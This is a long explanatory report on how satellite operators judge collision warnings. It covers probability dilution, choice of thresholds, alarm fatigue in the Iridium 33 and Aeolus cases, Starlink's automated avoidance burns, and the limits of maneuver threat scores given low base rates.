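The proof draws a region for its own purpose, and one could object that nobody would ask about such a region. Balch and colleagues accept that someone must check in each application whether the affected statements matter. They matter for satellites because the size of the hardware fixes a tiny region, the collision disc, in advance. The false statement in this case is that the satellites will miss.

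Balch and colleagues then calculated how often the computed collision probability for a satellite heading for a direct hit would exceed 4.4 in 10,000, the threshold NASA's CARA team used at the time. If the objects are small and the uncertainty is equal in both directions, the highest probability the formula can give is R²/2σ². The chance of failing to flag a direct hit is the threshold divided by that maximum. The table applies this rule to a combined radius of 10 meters and three thresholds.

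| σ | Direct hits flagged at 4.4 in 10,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 91% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 200 m | 65% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 500 m | 0% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 2,000 m | 0% | 0% | 92% |

Carpenter, Davison and colleagues confirmed one of these cases by simulation in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025). They generated 10,000 predictions of a dead-center collision with a σ of 100 meters. The predicted miss distance was larger than the combined radius in 99.5 percent of them, and the computed collision probability was below 1 in 10,000 in 2 percent. A warning threshold of 1 in 10,000 would therefore have left 1 in 50 of these collisions unflagged, so the threshold is not the share of real collisions that go unflagged.

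The probability may still be correct. The percentages in the table show how often the rule would flag objects that were going to collide, whereas an operator usually wants to know how likely a collision is, given the data. At a σ of 2,000 meters, the rule would miss every direct hit, but the chance of a collision could still be about 1 in 80,000, because the great majority of passes that look like this one are harmless.

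Carpenter and colleagues show that the usual formula gives a legitimate Bayesian probability if, before anyone tracked the object, it was equally likely to cross at any point. Limiting the possible points to the screening volume is more realistic and changes the result little. If the covariances are also right, the number can be accurate on average over many similar passes. A low number is still poor evidence that a particular pass is safe, and a controller who treats it as an all-clear makes much the same mistake as one who assumes there is no danger because no alarm has sounded.

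### Alternatives, and why practitioners keep the probability

Balch and colleagues propose drawing an uncertainty ellipsoid around each object and acting if the two overlap. They calculate that using ellipsoids of four standard deviations would cap the risk of collision at 0.227 percent if the errors are unbiased and normally distributed. An overlap means only that the data do not rule out a collision, so when the possible collision is still several days away, they recommend more tracking before a burn.

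Carpenter and colleagues prefer to test the hypothesis that the objects will collide. For a direct hit and equal uncertainties, the p-value is the second factor in the formula, exp(−d²/2σ²). In the worked example, it rises from almost zero when the uncertainty is 100 meters to 0.97 when it is 2,000 meters, so poor tracking cannot dilute it. A p-value of 0.97 means that the data are entirely compatible with a direct hit, but a controller could easily misread it as a 97 percent chance of collision, which would overstate the probability by a factor of about 80,000.

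The comparison of the two measures used 19,317 real encounters, each turned into one artificial hit and one artificial miss. The p-value separated hits from misses better than the probability did. This is good evidence that it sorts encounters better, but because half the test cases were hits, the comparison does not measure how many extra burns the method would require when almost every pass is a miss.

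Practitioners worry mainly about the number of burns. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, applied several rules to messages that CARA received from October 2018 to December 2023. For satellites at 600 to 800 kilometers, with the decision made one day ahead, the probability exceeded 1 in 10,000 about 1.1 times per satellite per year. A three-standard-deviation version of the overlap rule would have required action 78 times. At 350 to 500 kilometers, the figures were about 8 and 247, respectively, and few missions could work with as many interruptions as the overlap rule would cause.

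Hejduk and Snow also defend presuming a miss until there is good evidence of danger. They argue that tracking too poor to show where the object will pass is also a poor basis for planning a burn, which would have to be large and could make matters worse. They add that about 92 percent of the objects in low orbit large enough to disable a satellite are too small to track, and that operators already accept that risk. This last argument is weaker, because operators can often ask for more tracking of an object in the catalog but can do nothing about one too small to track.

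Their own figures suggest a compromise. They counted cases in which the probability was below the threshold but would have exceeded it at the same miss distance if σ had taken the value that maximizes the probability. They found about 1.1 such cases per satellite per year in the higher band, as many as the ordinary rule caught, and 3.5 in the lower band. Hejduk and Snow conclude that operators could probably handle the extra cases. Hejduk and colleagues had earlier argued for treating diluted probabilities like any others. Hejduk is also a co-author of the paper by Carpenter and colleagues, so the two camps now overlap.

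Some software already reports the peak. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* tells users of its conjunction tool to use this "Max Pc" when the uncertainty is large, and to act if it exceeds their threshold. In the worked example, this advice would replace 1.2×10⁻⁵ with 1.5×10⁻⁴ and recommend a burn. The name "Max Pc" is misleading because the figure is a maximum only for the current miss distance. Better tracking could well reduce that distance and push the probability higher.

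### Choosing a threshold

In decision theory, a simple rule says when to act:

Act if P > C/L

The probability threshold for acting is C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. If a burn costs $10,000 in fuel and lost service, and a collision would destroy a $100 million satellite, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. For a $1 million satellite with the same burn cost, it would be 1 in 100. That may suit the owner, but debris from a collision would endanger everyone else in nearby orbits. If L includes their losses, the threshold should be lower.

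Carpenter and colleagues say operators' common thresholds evolved over decades with little regard to error rates. NASA recommends acting when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000 and suggests 1 in 100,000 for more cautious missions. It justifies the 1 in 10,000 threshold mainly by its wide acceptance and its record of balancing safety against disruption. If a mission has too many serious conjunctions to handle, NASA allows a threshold ten times more lenient for collisions that would create little debris.

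The European Space Agency (ESA) also typically acts when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026). The paper reports that SpaceX first set Starlink's threshold at 1 in 100,000 and later lowered it to 1 in 1,000,000. By the cost-loss rule, SpaceX behaves as if a collision would cost a million times as much as a burn, while NASA and ESA behave as if it would cost ten thousand times as much. Automation probably makes each Starlink burn cheap, and small risks add up across thousands of satellites.

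A lower threshold also partly protects against dilution. With a σ of 2,000 meters and a combined radius of 10 meters, SpaceX's threshold would flag 92 percent of direct hits, while NASA's and ESA's would flag none. But a lower threshold also causes a great many unnecessary burns. No single threshold gives the same protection at every level of tracking quality, which is one of the main objections Balch and colleagues raise.

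NASA adds a separate rule to act when the predicted miss distance is smaller than the combined radius of the two objects, even if the probability is low. Hejduk and Snow, in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, consider this rule essentially political. When the probability is low, a burn hardly reduces the statistical risk, but it saves the operator from explaining why a satellite did not maneuver when the forecast predicted a collision. Such forecasts are very rare. In CARA's database, about 0.005 percent of events had a miss distance below 20 meters.

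### How the number moves before the pass

Screening usually finds a conjunction about a week ahead, when the uncertainty is large. New tracking and a shorter forecast then shrink it. The probability typically rises and then falls as this happens, as the worked example shows when read from the bottom row up. It goes from 1.2×10⁻⁵ to 1.5×10⁻⁴, then to 5.5×10⁻⁵ and finally to 2×10⁻⁸, although the predicted miss distance never changes. A rising probability is therefore normal in the early days, even for a harmless pass.

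Real sequences are less smooth because the miss distance also changes with each update. Sometimes the probability never drops as expected. Carpenter and colleagues describe a pass between NASA's TIMED satellite, which cannot maneuver, and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2221. The probability kept rising to high levels until closest approach, but the satellites missed each other.

Two objects that are going to collide can have a low computed probability of collision beforehand. With a combined radius of 10 meters and a σ of 100 meters, the probability cannot exceed about 0.5 percent. A controller who waited for a figure such as 50 percent before acting would in most cases wait too long.

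The threshold matters most at the maneuver commitment point, the last moment when an operator can decide to maneuver and still complete the burn in time. Before then, a warning is mainly useful as a reason to investigate. Hejduk and Pachura (2017), in *Screening Volume Sizing*, describe analysts checking the orbit solution for errors and requesting more tracking when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10 million.

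Waiting usually shows that no burn is necessary, but if one is, it will have to be larger. NASA says there is no clear rule for when to decide, and that the choice often depends on staffing and how disruptive a large burn would be. Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, trained software to choose the time and compared it with always deciding 24 hours ahead. On historical conjunctions, the software used less fuel per burn because it acted earlier, but more fuel in total because it made more burns.

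The update schedule can also affect what a controller sees. The military screens about every eight hours, half as often as TraCSS, and Wolff and colleagues found that major changes commonly appeared in TraCSS four to eight hours sooner. Unlike TraCSS, the military saves computing power by running one full screening of low orbit a day and using it to select objects with a probability above 1 in 10 million for the day's other routine screenings. A conjunction that starts below that level and then becomes dangerous could go unnoticed for hours.

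### What an operator can check

NASA generally considers an object poorly tracked if the forecast extends further ahead than the length of the observation period used to fit the object's orbit. It advises against basing a burn on such data. Outside operators can apply this test only roughly because the government obscures the exact time of the last observation for security reasons, according to Wolff and colleagues.

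Covariance realism, meaning whether actual errors are as large as the covariance implies, is harder to judge. If the predicted crossing point keeps jumping by several times σ from one message to the next, the stated uncertainty is probably too small. Operators can also test past forecasts for their own satellite directly against its GPS positions. How much an error in σ affects the probability depends on the case. In the worked example, if the stated σ is 100 meters and the true σ is 200, the probability is about 3,000 times too low. If the stated σ is 350 meters and the true σ is 700, the probability is too high, but by less than a factor of two.

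A second provider's solution is a useful check only if it is at least partly independent, and TraCSS shares the military's software and most of its data. When Wolff and colleagues gave both systems the same inputs, only five of 72,356 messages differed, all by negligible amounts. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the orbit data used as inputs are accurate.

NASA's solutions differ more. Newman's *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (2025) explains that the military updates most orbits automatically, with no human review unless the process fails. When a conjunction involves one of the roughly 100 satellites NASA protects, the agency's analysts examine the tracking data, refit both orbits by hand, and use the protected satellite's actual size in the calculation. Newman expects the two probabilities to differ and advises NASA officials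 to use their agency's figure. Most companies do not get this service, and NASA's analysts still depend largely on military tracking. Measurements from a separate commercial radar would test the orbit itself.

Even a perfectly computed probability doesn't show why it is high or low. In the worked example, a σ of 2,000 meters and a σ of about 156 meters both give a probability of 1.2×10⁻⁵. The pass with the larger σ calls for more tracking, while the other is well tracked and probably needs no action. An operator can tell them apart by dividing σ by the miss distance, which gives 4 for the first pass and 0.3 for the second. A ratio above about 0.7 means that the probability is diluted.

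## How satellite operators respond to repeated collision warnings

An operator can learn to spot a diluted probability, but each check takes time and warnings are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue as an Operational Safety Concern for Space Traffic Controllers* (Wiley, Roy and Anderson, 2020) reports that the US military squadron that then issued collision warnings provided data on 308,984 events in 2017, nearly 850 a day.

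### Many warnings, few burns

Few organizations publish both their warnings and their responses. The French space agency, CNES, did so for the 15 satellites it screened in low orbit in 2008. Weeden reports in *Billiards in space* that CNES had 881 close-approach alerts that year, nearly 60 per satellite. The probability of collision exceeded 1 in 10,000 for 344 alerts, 1 in 1,000 for 13, and 1 in 100 for two. Only the last two required a burn, about one for every 440 alerts.

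India's satellites drew more than 150,000 alerts in 2025 and made 18 avoidance maneuvers, according to Asianet Newsable. That is one maneuver for about every 8,300 alerts, but the count probably includes repeated messages about the same pass. If each pass produced about 20 messages, there was one maneuver for roughly every 400 passes, close to the French ratio.

ESA (2025) reports that the number of events that trigger avoidance procedures rises each year, especially in low orbits. Monthly figures are less steady. British-licensed satellites received 2,117 alerts in February 2026 but 1,847 in March, according to FOD News (2026). The National Space Operations Centre's *How we protected the UK and space in June 2026* (2026) reports a 12 percent rise from May to June. Because the monthly figures vary this much, a few months of data are a poor guide to the trend.

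Better tracking usually lowers the collision probability before operators have to commit to a burn, so a low burn rate does not show that they neglect the other warnings. An operator would be neglecting a warning if it did nothing when the probability was still above its own threshold at the last moment to act. Totals of alerts and burns cannot show how often that happens.

### Alarm fatigue and the meaning of a safe pass

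Alarm fatigue resembles the cry-wolf effect, but both false and irrelevant alarms can cause it. Wiley and colleagues conclude that satellite operators are very likely to develop it. They did not measure any operators, but inferred this from a review of literature on conjunction alerts and on how other industries, including medicine, reduce alarm fatigue. Satellite control resembles a hospital ward in having frequent alarms, few real emergencies and serious consequences for missing one. The inference is plausible and fits some of the cry-wolf experiments.

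Part of the argument is also circular because it relies on calling a warning technically "irrelevant" or "false" when an operator chooses not to respond to it. The operator's inaction is not evidence of whether the warning was right.

A safe pass does not show that a collision warning was wrong. Suppose an operator ignores 1,000 warnings, each of which correctly gives a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. There is about a 90 percent chance that no collision will occur, which would leave the operator with a perfect record of ignoring accurate warnings.

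Moriba Jah, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Aerospace America that some operators decline to move their satellites partly because nothing bad happened when they ignored earlier alarms. He expects their luck to run out. This is expert opinion, and he offers no interviews or counts to support it. If he is right, the habit of ignoring alarms grows much like the habit of skipping checks that Manzey's group described, but it would be harder to break because an operator's first visible failure may be the loss of a satellite.

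Jah says false positives desensitize operators, and he hopes better algorithms will limit warnings to genuine risks. A warning that precedes a safe pass may result from bad tracking, in which case better data could have prevented it. But if the chance of collision really was 1 in 1,000 given the available data, the warning was correct despite the safe pass, and no algorithm using the same data could have picked out the one dangerous pass in a thousand. Tracking after the pass can help distinguish these cases by showing whether the actual miss distance was within the predicted uncertainty. Operators who did this routinely would get some of the feedback that collision warnings otherwise lack.

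### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

Public warnings preceded the 2009 collision between the working satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251, but they varied too much to make it a clear case of an ignored alarm. SOCRATES, a free service that screened publicly available orbits, listed the pair in all 14 reports it issued during the preceding week, according to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009). The predicted miss distance varied from 117 meters to 1.8 kilometers, and the pair's rank among all predicted approaches varied from 11th to 1,611th. In the last report, less than two hours before the collision, the pair ranked 152nd, with a predicted miss distance of 584 meters.

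Each weekly forecast predicted between 1,007 and 1,095 approaches within five kilometers for Iridium's satellites alone. The approach that led to the collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 ranked 64th among them on average. To catch it from the rankings, Iridium would have had to treat dozens of harmless passes as equally urgent. The public orbit data were also off by one or two kilometers before anyone projected them forward, and they came with no stated uncertainty, according to an Iridium engineer (Shepperd, in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251*).

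The military had also sent Iridium warnings. In June 2007, John Campbell, an Iridium executive, told a forum that the company received about 400 reports a week of objects passing within five kilometers of its satellites. He said the errors were so large that "we might maneuver into a collision as well as move away from one". The Space Review's *Billiards in space* also quotes him as saying that the company's policy was to "grit our teeth and hold our breath".

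After the collision, Iridium denied that it had come to ignore such reports and said it had received no advance warning. Wolf's *Iridium says in dark before orbital crash* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the military "did not predict this collision". Weeden inferred from such statements that either Iridium or the military had stopped the screening sometime after July 2007.

Campbell had estimated the risk of a collision at about 1 in 50 million per approach. At 400 approaches a week, that gives a 0.4 percent chance of a collision in ten years. The estimate was probably much too low, though years of safe passes could not have revealed this. If objects that pass within five kilometers are equally likely to cross anywhere in a circle of that radius, odds of 1 in 50 million imply a target only 70 centimeters in radius. Iridium's engineers now use 3.9 meters for the satellite alone,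 which would make the odds 1 in 1.6 million and the ten-year risk about 12 percent. A sphere of that size includes a lot of empty space, so the true risk is probably between the two estimates.

Better data existed, but it was split between the military and Iridium. The military had an accurate orbit for Cosmos 2251 but did not share it. Iridium knew that its satellite would fire a thruster twice, about nine hours before the collision, to keep its place in the constellation. Each burn changed the satellite's speed by only about two millimeters a second, but together they moved it roughly 400 meters along its path by the time of the collision. The military had no way to receive Iridium's plans and too little time to detect the burns itself.

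In 2011, Iridium and the military reran the event with archived data. Shepperd gives the collision probabilities they would have seen if they had combined their information.

| Data used for Iridium 33 | February 7 | February 9 | February 10, after the burns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military orbit, no burn plan | 1.2×10⁻²³ | 2.6×10⁻⁵¹ | 4.9×10⁻⁴ |
| Military orbit plus planned burns | 2.8×10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0×10⁻⁸ | 1.1×10⁻³ |
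| Iridium orbit and burn plan | 1.1×10⁻¹¹ | 1.0×10⁻³ | 7.4×10⁻² |
| Same, with a more cautious uncertainty | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 3.3×10⁻² | 7.8×10⁻² |

Twenty-one hours before the collision, the military's data alone would have given a collision probability of practically zero, because the calculation would have used a path that Iridium 33 was about to leave. With Iridium's data added and a cautious estimate of uncertainty, the probability was already above 1 in 10,000 three days ahead, and it was 3.3 percent on February 9, the day Iridium planned the burns. Shepperd calculates that even after those burns, Iridium could have begun another by 15:45, more than an hour before the collision.

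Alarm fatigue is therefore a poor explanation for this collision. Iridium's executives had clearly stopped expecting much from their warnings in 2007, but the warnings available in 2009 did not single out the dangerous pass, so a more attentive controller would hardly have done better. The table also shows that sharing data can still produce a misleadingly low risk estimate. Simply adding the planned burns to the military's orbit on February 9 gave a collision probability of 1 in 100 million, far below any common threshold, probably because the stated uncertainty was too small or because the model used the wrong size for Cosmos 2251.

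The military expanded its screening within months. In April 2009, a general said the military might reach its goal of screening 800 maneuverable satellites before October, according to SatNews' *Pentagon May Reach Satellite Analysis Goal Early* (2009). Iridium now sends its planned paths, including every burn, for screening.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In 2019, two satellite operators had good data about a dangerous pass and were already in contact, but a paging system fault left one of them uninformed. ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and SpaceX's Starlink 44 were due to pass close to each other at 11:02 UTC on Monday, September 2. According to ESA (2019), its team watched the collision probability rise and contacted SpaceX on the Wednesday before. SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to act.

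That answer was reasonable at the time. The collision probability was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX maintained in a statement published by ROOM (2019) that both sides had judged a maneuver unnecessary. On Thursday evening the probability rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA prepared a burn to raise Aeolus by 350 meters and kept monitoring the risk. By Sunday the probability was around 1 in 1,000, so ESA sent the commands, and Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, about 45 minutes before the predicted pass. Aeolus made contact as expected about half an hour after the pass.

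SpaceX's controller did not see ESA's later messages. The company blamed a bug in its on-call paging system and said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. SpaceX's final figure for the collision probability was 1.69×10⁻³, or about 1 in 590, some 75 times higher than when the two teams last exchanged emails. SpaceX's David Goldstein later named both the bug and the US holiday weekend as factors, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*.

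The controller may have assumed that nothing had changed because no paging alert arrived. That would have been weak evidence, since collision probabilities often rise in the days before a close approach, but the public accounts do not establish what the controller looked at or thought. They do show that a warning can fail even when the tracking and calculation work. An unanswered email can look like a decision not to move the satellite, but a system that required the other operator to confirm receipt would reveal such a fault.

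In this case, leaving Starlink 44 in its orbit also met ESA's needs. ESA said the early exchange let it plan a burn knowing that the satellite would stay on its predicted path. If two operators both maneuver without telling each other, they can create a new collision course.

Starlink satellites could already avoid collisions automatically in 2019, but SpaceX used the function only in operational orbits. The company had switched it off on Starlink 44, which it was lowering to about 310 kilometers to test the satellite's propulsion. Avoiding a collision therefore depended on a person with a pager.

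### Automation and the 207,152 burns

Starlink now makes most avoidance decisions without a person considering each event. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites maneuver when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, with additional criteria based on miss distance. In 2024, the threshold was 1 in 1 million. From December 2025 to May 2026, Starlink's first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance maneuvers and its second-generation satellites made 142,015, for a total of 207,152, or about 1,140 a day.

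Most of these burns did not prevent a collision. If each had responded to a probability exactly at the threshold, skipping all of them would have carried about a 6 percent chance of a collision in six months. The real figure is uncertain because many probabilities were presumably higher, while the miss-distance criteria may have triggered burns at lower ones. Automating the decision to burn removes the risk of alarm fatigue that a human controller would clearly face if asked to approve a burn every 76 seconds, nearly always for a harmless pass.

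The number of burns has grown eightfold in three years, but much of the growth came from changes in SpaceX's own rules.

| Six months ending | Avoidance maneuvers | Probability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,299 | 1 in 100,000 |
| November 2023 | about 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | lowered during the period |
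| November 2025 | 148,696 | 3 in 10,000,000 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 3 in 10,000,000 |

The first jump came almost entirely from the lower threshold. Hugh Lewis, a British space debris specialist, estimated that Starlink satellites would have made only about 25,000 maneuvers in the six months to May 2024 under the old rule, as Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (2024) reports. The next jump, from 50,666 (Advanced Television, *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision*, 2025) to 144,404, coincided with another cut in the threshold. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* notes that the lower threshold makes it difficult to draw conclusions about conditions in orbit.

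The latest rise, of 39 percent, is different because the stated probability threshold did not change. Fleet growth explains only a small part of it. SpaceX's figures imply an average of about 42 burns per satellite per year, up from at most 33 in the previous six months, when the fleet had more than 9,000 satellites. More traffic is a likely cause, as is SpaceX's plan, described in Alta Grove's *SpaceX*, to lower 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometers during 2026. The miss-distance criteria could also have contributed if SpaceX introduced or tightened them during the period, but its totals do not show how many burns those criteria triggered.

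A few objects cause a disproportionate share of avoidance maneuvers. The ten that caused the most were all satellites rather than debris, and Starlink satellites maneuvered 13,541 times to avoid them, 6.5 percent of the total. The Chinese satellite Honghu-2 accounted for 1,740 maneuvers, up from 1,143 in the previous six months.

Lewis argues that after enough burns, SpaceX will be left with a risk it cannot remove. In Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026), he puts the remaining collision probability after each burn at about one in a million and expects the constellation to reach a million total burns as early as June 2027. The chance of at least one collision would then be 63 percent. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a remaining probability of one in a million would still be above SpaceX's threshold. Iridium plans its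 burns to reduce the probability to about a thirtieth of its own threshold. If SpaceX did the same, the risk over a million burns would be about 1 percent. Neither calculation includes passes for which the satellites had the wrong data.

Avoidance burns also complicate other operators' warnings. A study by the tracking company COMSPOC, cited in Pultarova's 2024 article, found that each avoidance maneuver disrupts forecasts of a satellite's path for several days, with errors of up to 40 kilometers. Operators can largely avoid this problem by using the updated paths that Starlink publishes every hour.

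### What people still decide

People at SpaceX set the threshold, and Lewis estimates that lowering it in 2024 produced about 25,000 extra burns in six months. They can also decide which satellites the automation covers, as they did with Starlink 44. In 2019 Goldstein said that controllers on the ground double-checked the satellites' decisions. With more than 1,100 burns a day, a useful human check would have to sample the burns or look for unusual patterns.

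People still handle some of the coordination between operators. SpaceX reports that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026 and usually moved its own satellite. When another company's satellite is crossing a Starlink orbit, the two companies typically divide responsibility by time. The other company handles the risk until shortly before the pass, when Starlink takes over. Starlink can then act if the other satellite has moved too little or not at all, and the companies don't have to negotiate each event. Outside such agreements, other operators moved their satellites for Starlink fewer than 20 times.

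SpaceX argues that some events leave no time for human approval. In late 2025, a satellite whose operator did not share its plans was due to miss a Starlink satellite by about 9,000 meters. It maneuvered five hours before the pass, reducing the predicted miss distance to about 60 meters. SpaceX's *Stargaze* credits the detection to a tracking system that uses star cameras on SpaceX's satellites, and reports that the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. SpaceX opened the service to outside operators in August 2026. The event is good evidence for fast detection but weaker evidence against human approval, because the response left about four hours to spare. However, a controller with hundreds of other cases might not have reached this one in time.

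### When the other satellite's position is wrong

Before that maneuver, SpaceX put the chance of collision at zero. That figure was correct only if the other satellite did not maneuver, just as the military's tiny probability for Iridium 33 depended on that satellite not firing its thrusters. A collision probability ordinarily accounts for errors in tracking and forecasting, but it cannot account for an unannounced burn. In such a case, automation that acts only when the probability exceeds a threshold will do nothing until new data arrive, however low the threshold is.

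SpaceX's filing describes several problems with the data used to screen for collisions. Some operators of maneuvering satellites stop uploading their predicted paths for long periods, or upload them too late for screening. Others submit physically implausible paths, such as one that would take a satellite from a stable circular orbit down into the atmosphere. Some understate their uncertainty, which can make a dangerous pass look safe. After a launch, a day to several weeks may also pass before the military catalogs and screens the new satellites.

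Missing data leads to automation bias only if the controller has some other sign of danger. For example, a controller may know that another satellite maneuvers often and that its operator shares no data, but still treat a clear screen as proof of safety. Automated avoidance may make this error more likely, because controllers who no longer handle individual passes have less reason to learn which operators' data are unreliable. No one has tested this on Starlink's controllers.

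Operators at an invitation-only workshop in September 2025 worried about the same gaps. AMOS Conference's *International SSA Data Providers and Satellite Owner/Operators Workshop Key Findings* (2025) describes one operator that found 1,600 satellites in its part of space and had no contact information for about half of them. It emailed the roughly 60 operators it could reach, and eight replied. Participants also reported that inexperienced operators often do not know that collision-warning services exist, so these operators receive no warnings and cannot develop alarm fatigue.

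The workshop's findings do not include alarm fatigue. This is only slight evidence that operators do not suffer from it, because the agenda was about sharing data and reaching new participants, especially China. Companies reported some progress with China through personal contacts with Chinese commercial operators, who showed interest in coordinating maneuvers, but China still did not share its satellites' predicted paths or maneuver plans. Participants also said the current ways of exchanging information take too much labor to sustain as constellations grow.

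## Maneuver flags and threat scores, and how analysts treat them

When a foreign satellite moves toward a military one, an analyst may receive a single alert in which the move is labeled as a threat. The alert combines four claims, and the analyst can accept the first without accepting the last.

| Claim | What can test it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The orbit changed | New tracking data | Bad measurements, or two satellites mistaken for each other |
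| Someone changed it deliberately | The owner's word, or the size and direction of the change | A surge in air drag, a leak or a faulty thruster |
| The change was unusual | The satellite's history and the behavior of similar satellites | A routine burn judged against too short a history |
| The change was hostile | Intelligence about the owner's plans, or what the satellite does next | Inspection, servicing or formation flying |

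To detect a maneuver, software typically projects a satellite's old orbit forward and compares it with new tracking data. If the gap is larger than measurement error would explain, the software raises a maneuver flag. More tracking usually settles whether the orbit changed, if the satellite was being observed at the right time. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, collected space agencies' records of 1,626 burns by 19 satellites and tried to check simulations of the burns against observed orbits, but they had the necessary tracking data for only 607.

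A satellite's owner is the best source on whether a change was deliberate. In Via Satellite's *How Slingshot Aerospace's Agatha Tool Harnesses AI* (2025), Tim Solms, chief executive of the satellite tracking and analysis company Slingshot Aerospace, gave an example from a commercial fleet. The company's Agatha software flagged one satellite that was maneuvering differently from the others, and Slingshot told the owner that two of the satellite's thrusters were dead. The owner asked how Slingshot could tell. An analyst watching a foreign military satellite can rarely expect to discuss its behavior with the owner.

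Whether a change seems unusual depends on how much of the satellite's history it is compared with. Agatha uses the past 45 days for satellites in low orbit and the past 14 days for those in geostationary orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. A burn that a satellite makes every two months could therefore look new.

Tracking data cannot settle the last claim. In *PairWatch*, Kwon and Yoon (2026) built software that scores the relative motion of two satellites using public orbit data. They tested it on 11 documented approaches by Russian inspector satellites and on harmless pairs, including TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites that fly as little as 120 meters apart to map the Earth. A Russian approach scored higher than a record of the German pair only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Three competing neural networks did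 no better. People call the Russian approaches hostile and the German pair harmless because they know who owns the satellites and what they are for.

Dramatic movement is also a poor guide to threat. One common rule of thumb is to look for the largest swing from approaching to receding. In the same test, this rule ranked the Russian approaches below almost every routine maneuver, because an inspector satellite matches its target's orbit and so moves very little relative to it.

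### When the label comes first

The word "threat" implies hostility before the analyst has examined any evidence. An analyst who starts from that word may look for a reason to reject it, even though no evidence yet supports it. No published experiment has tested this on orbital analysts, but it would fit the behavior of the students in Spain's study, who reported too many targets even when the aid indicated low confidence.

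Some products issue alerts that partly repeat what the company already believed about a satellite's owner. According to LeoLabs' *Detect, monitor, and assess orbital threats*, the company bases its threat warnings on past close approaches and a curated catalog of adversary spacecraft, so a listed satellite is treated as more suspicious before it moves. Using such a catalog is a sensible way to narrow the search, but it offers little protection against satellites that nobody has listed. Solms expects the real threat to come from "gray" objects, which few people track or report on.

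Slingshot Aerospace's descriptions of Agatha show how easily a claim that activity is unusual can become a claim that it is suspicious. *How to Interpret Anomaly Analytics Charts* advises users to treat the score as "a review signal, not as a diagnosis". It lists innocent causes of a high score, including planned maneuvers, moves to a new orbital slot and changes in brightness caused by the viewing angle. But *Slingshot Portal Overview Tour* describes the tool as detecting "unexpected or suspicious" activity.

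Solms made a similar leap in his interview. "We don't attribute intent," he said, and then described a Chinese constellation that flies in groups of three. In one group, two satellites kept moving up and down together, and Agatha flagged them as unusual. "We think it's somebody hiding activity in a megaconstellation," he said. People at the company, not the software, inferred that motive. They may be right, but the movements he described would also fit a test of new hardware.

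In its announcement of Agatha, Slingshot Aerospace reported that it had trained the software on 60 years' worth of simulated constellation data and then tried it on real commercial fleets. The owners confirmed that the satellites it picked out had innocent differences from the rest in hardware, mission or operation. This is good evidence that Agatha can find unusual satellites, but it doesn't test whether the software can find hostile ones.

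### What a flag is worth when hostility is rare

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one maneuver in 10,000 is hostile. The true figure is unknown. Suppose also that the software catches 99 percent of hostile maneuvers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million maneuvers, the results would be:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

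The positive predictive value is 99/10,098, or about 1 percent. In its *Delta Product Sheet April 2026* (2026), LeoLabs reports detecting more than 2,000 maneuvers a day. At 2,000 a day, the imaginary software would raise about 20 flags daily, while a hostile maneuver would occur once every five days. An analyst would go through about 100 false alarms for each real one.

Such a flag would still be useful because it raises the estimated chance of hostility from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That is enough to justify pointing a telescope at the satellite, but not enough to assume that its owner is planning an attack.

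Catching every hostile maneuver, instead of 99 percent of them, would hardly change the share of flags that are true. Developers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01 percent, to make half the flags true. Analysts could get the same improvement without changing the software by applying it only where hostile maneuvers are more common. If one in 100 maneuvers near important military satellites were hostile, half of the flags there would be true. An analyst who has learned to trust flags there would trust them far too much when watching the whole catalog.

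Existing tests are much too small to demonstrate a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent. With the German formation left out, PairWatch gave all 11 Russian approaches higher scores than any of 82 harmless records. With no false alarms in 82 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Kwon and Yoon add that the separation held in all 1,000 random resamples of their data, but this was inevitable because every Russian approach in the original data already outscored every harmless record.

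### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 percent chance

A threat score is calibrated if it matches how often alerts with that score are true. Among many alerts scored 0.9, about 90 percent should be real. Many scores between 0 and 1 measure something other than this frequency.

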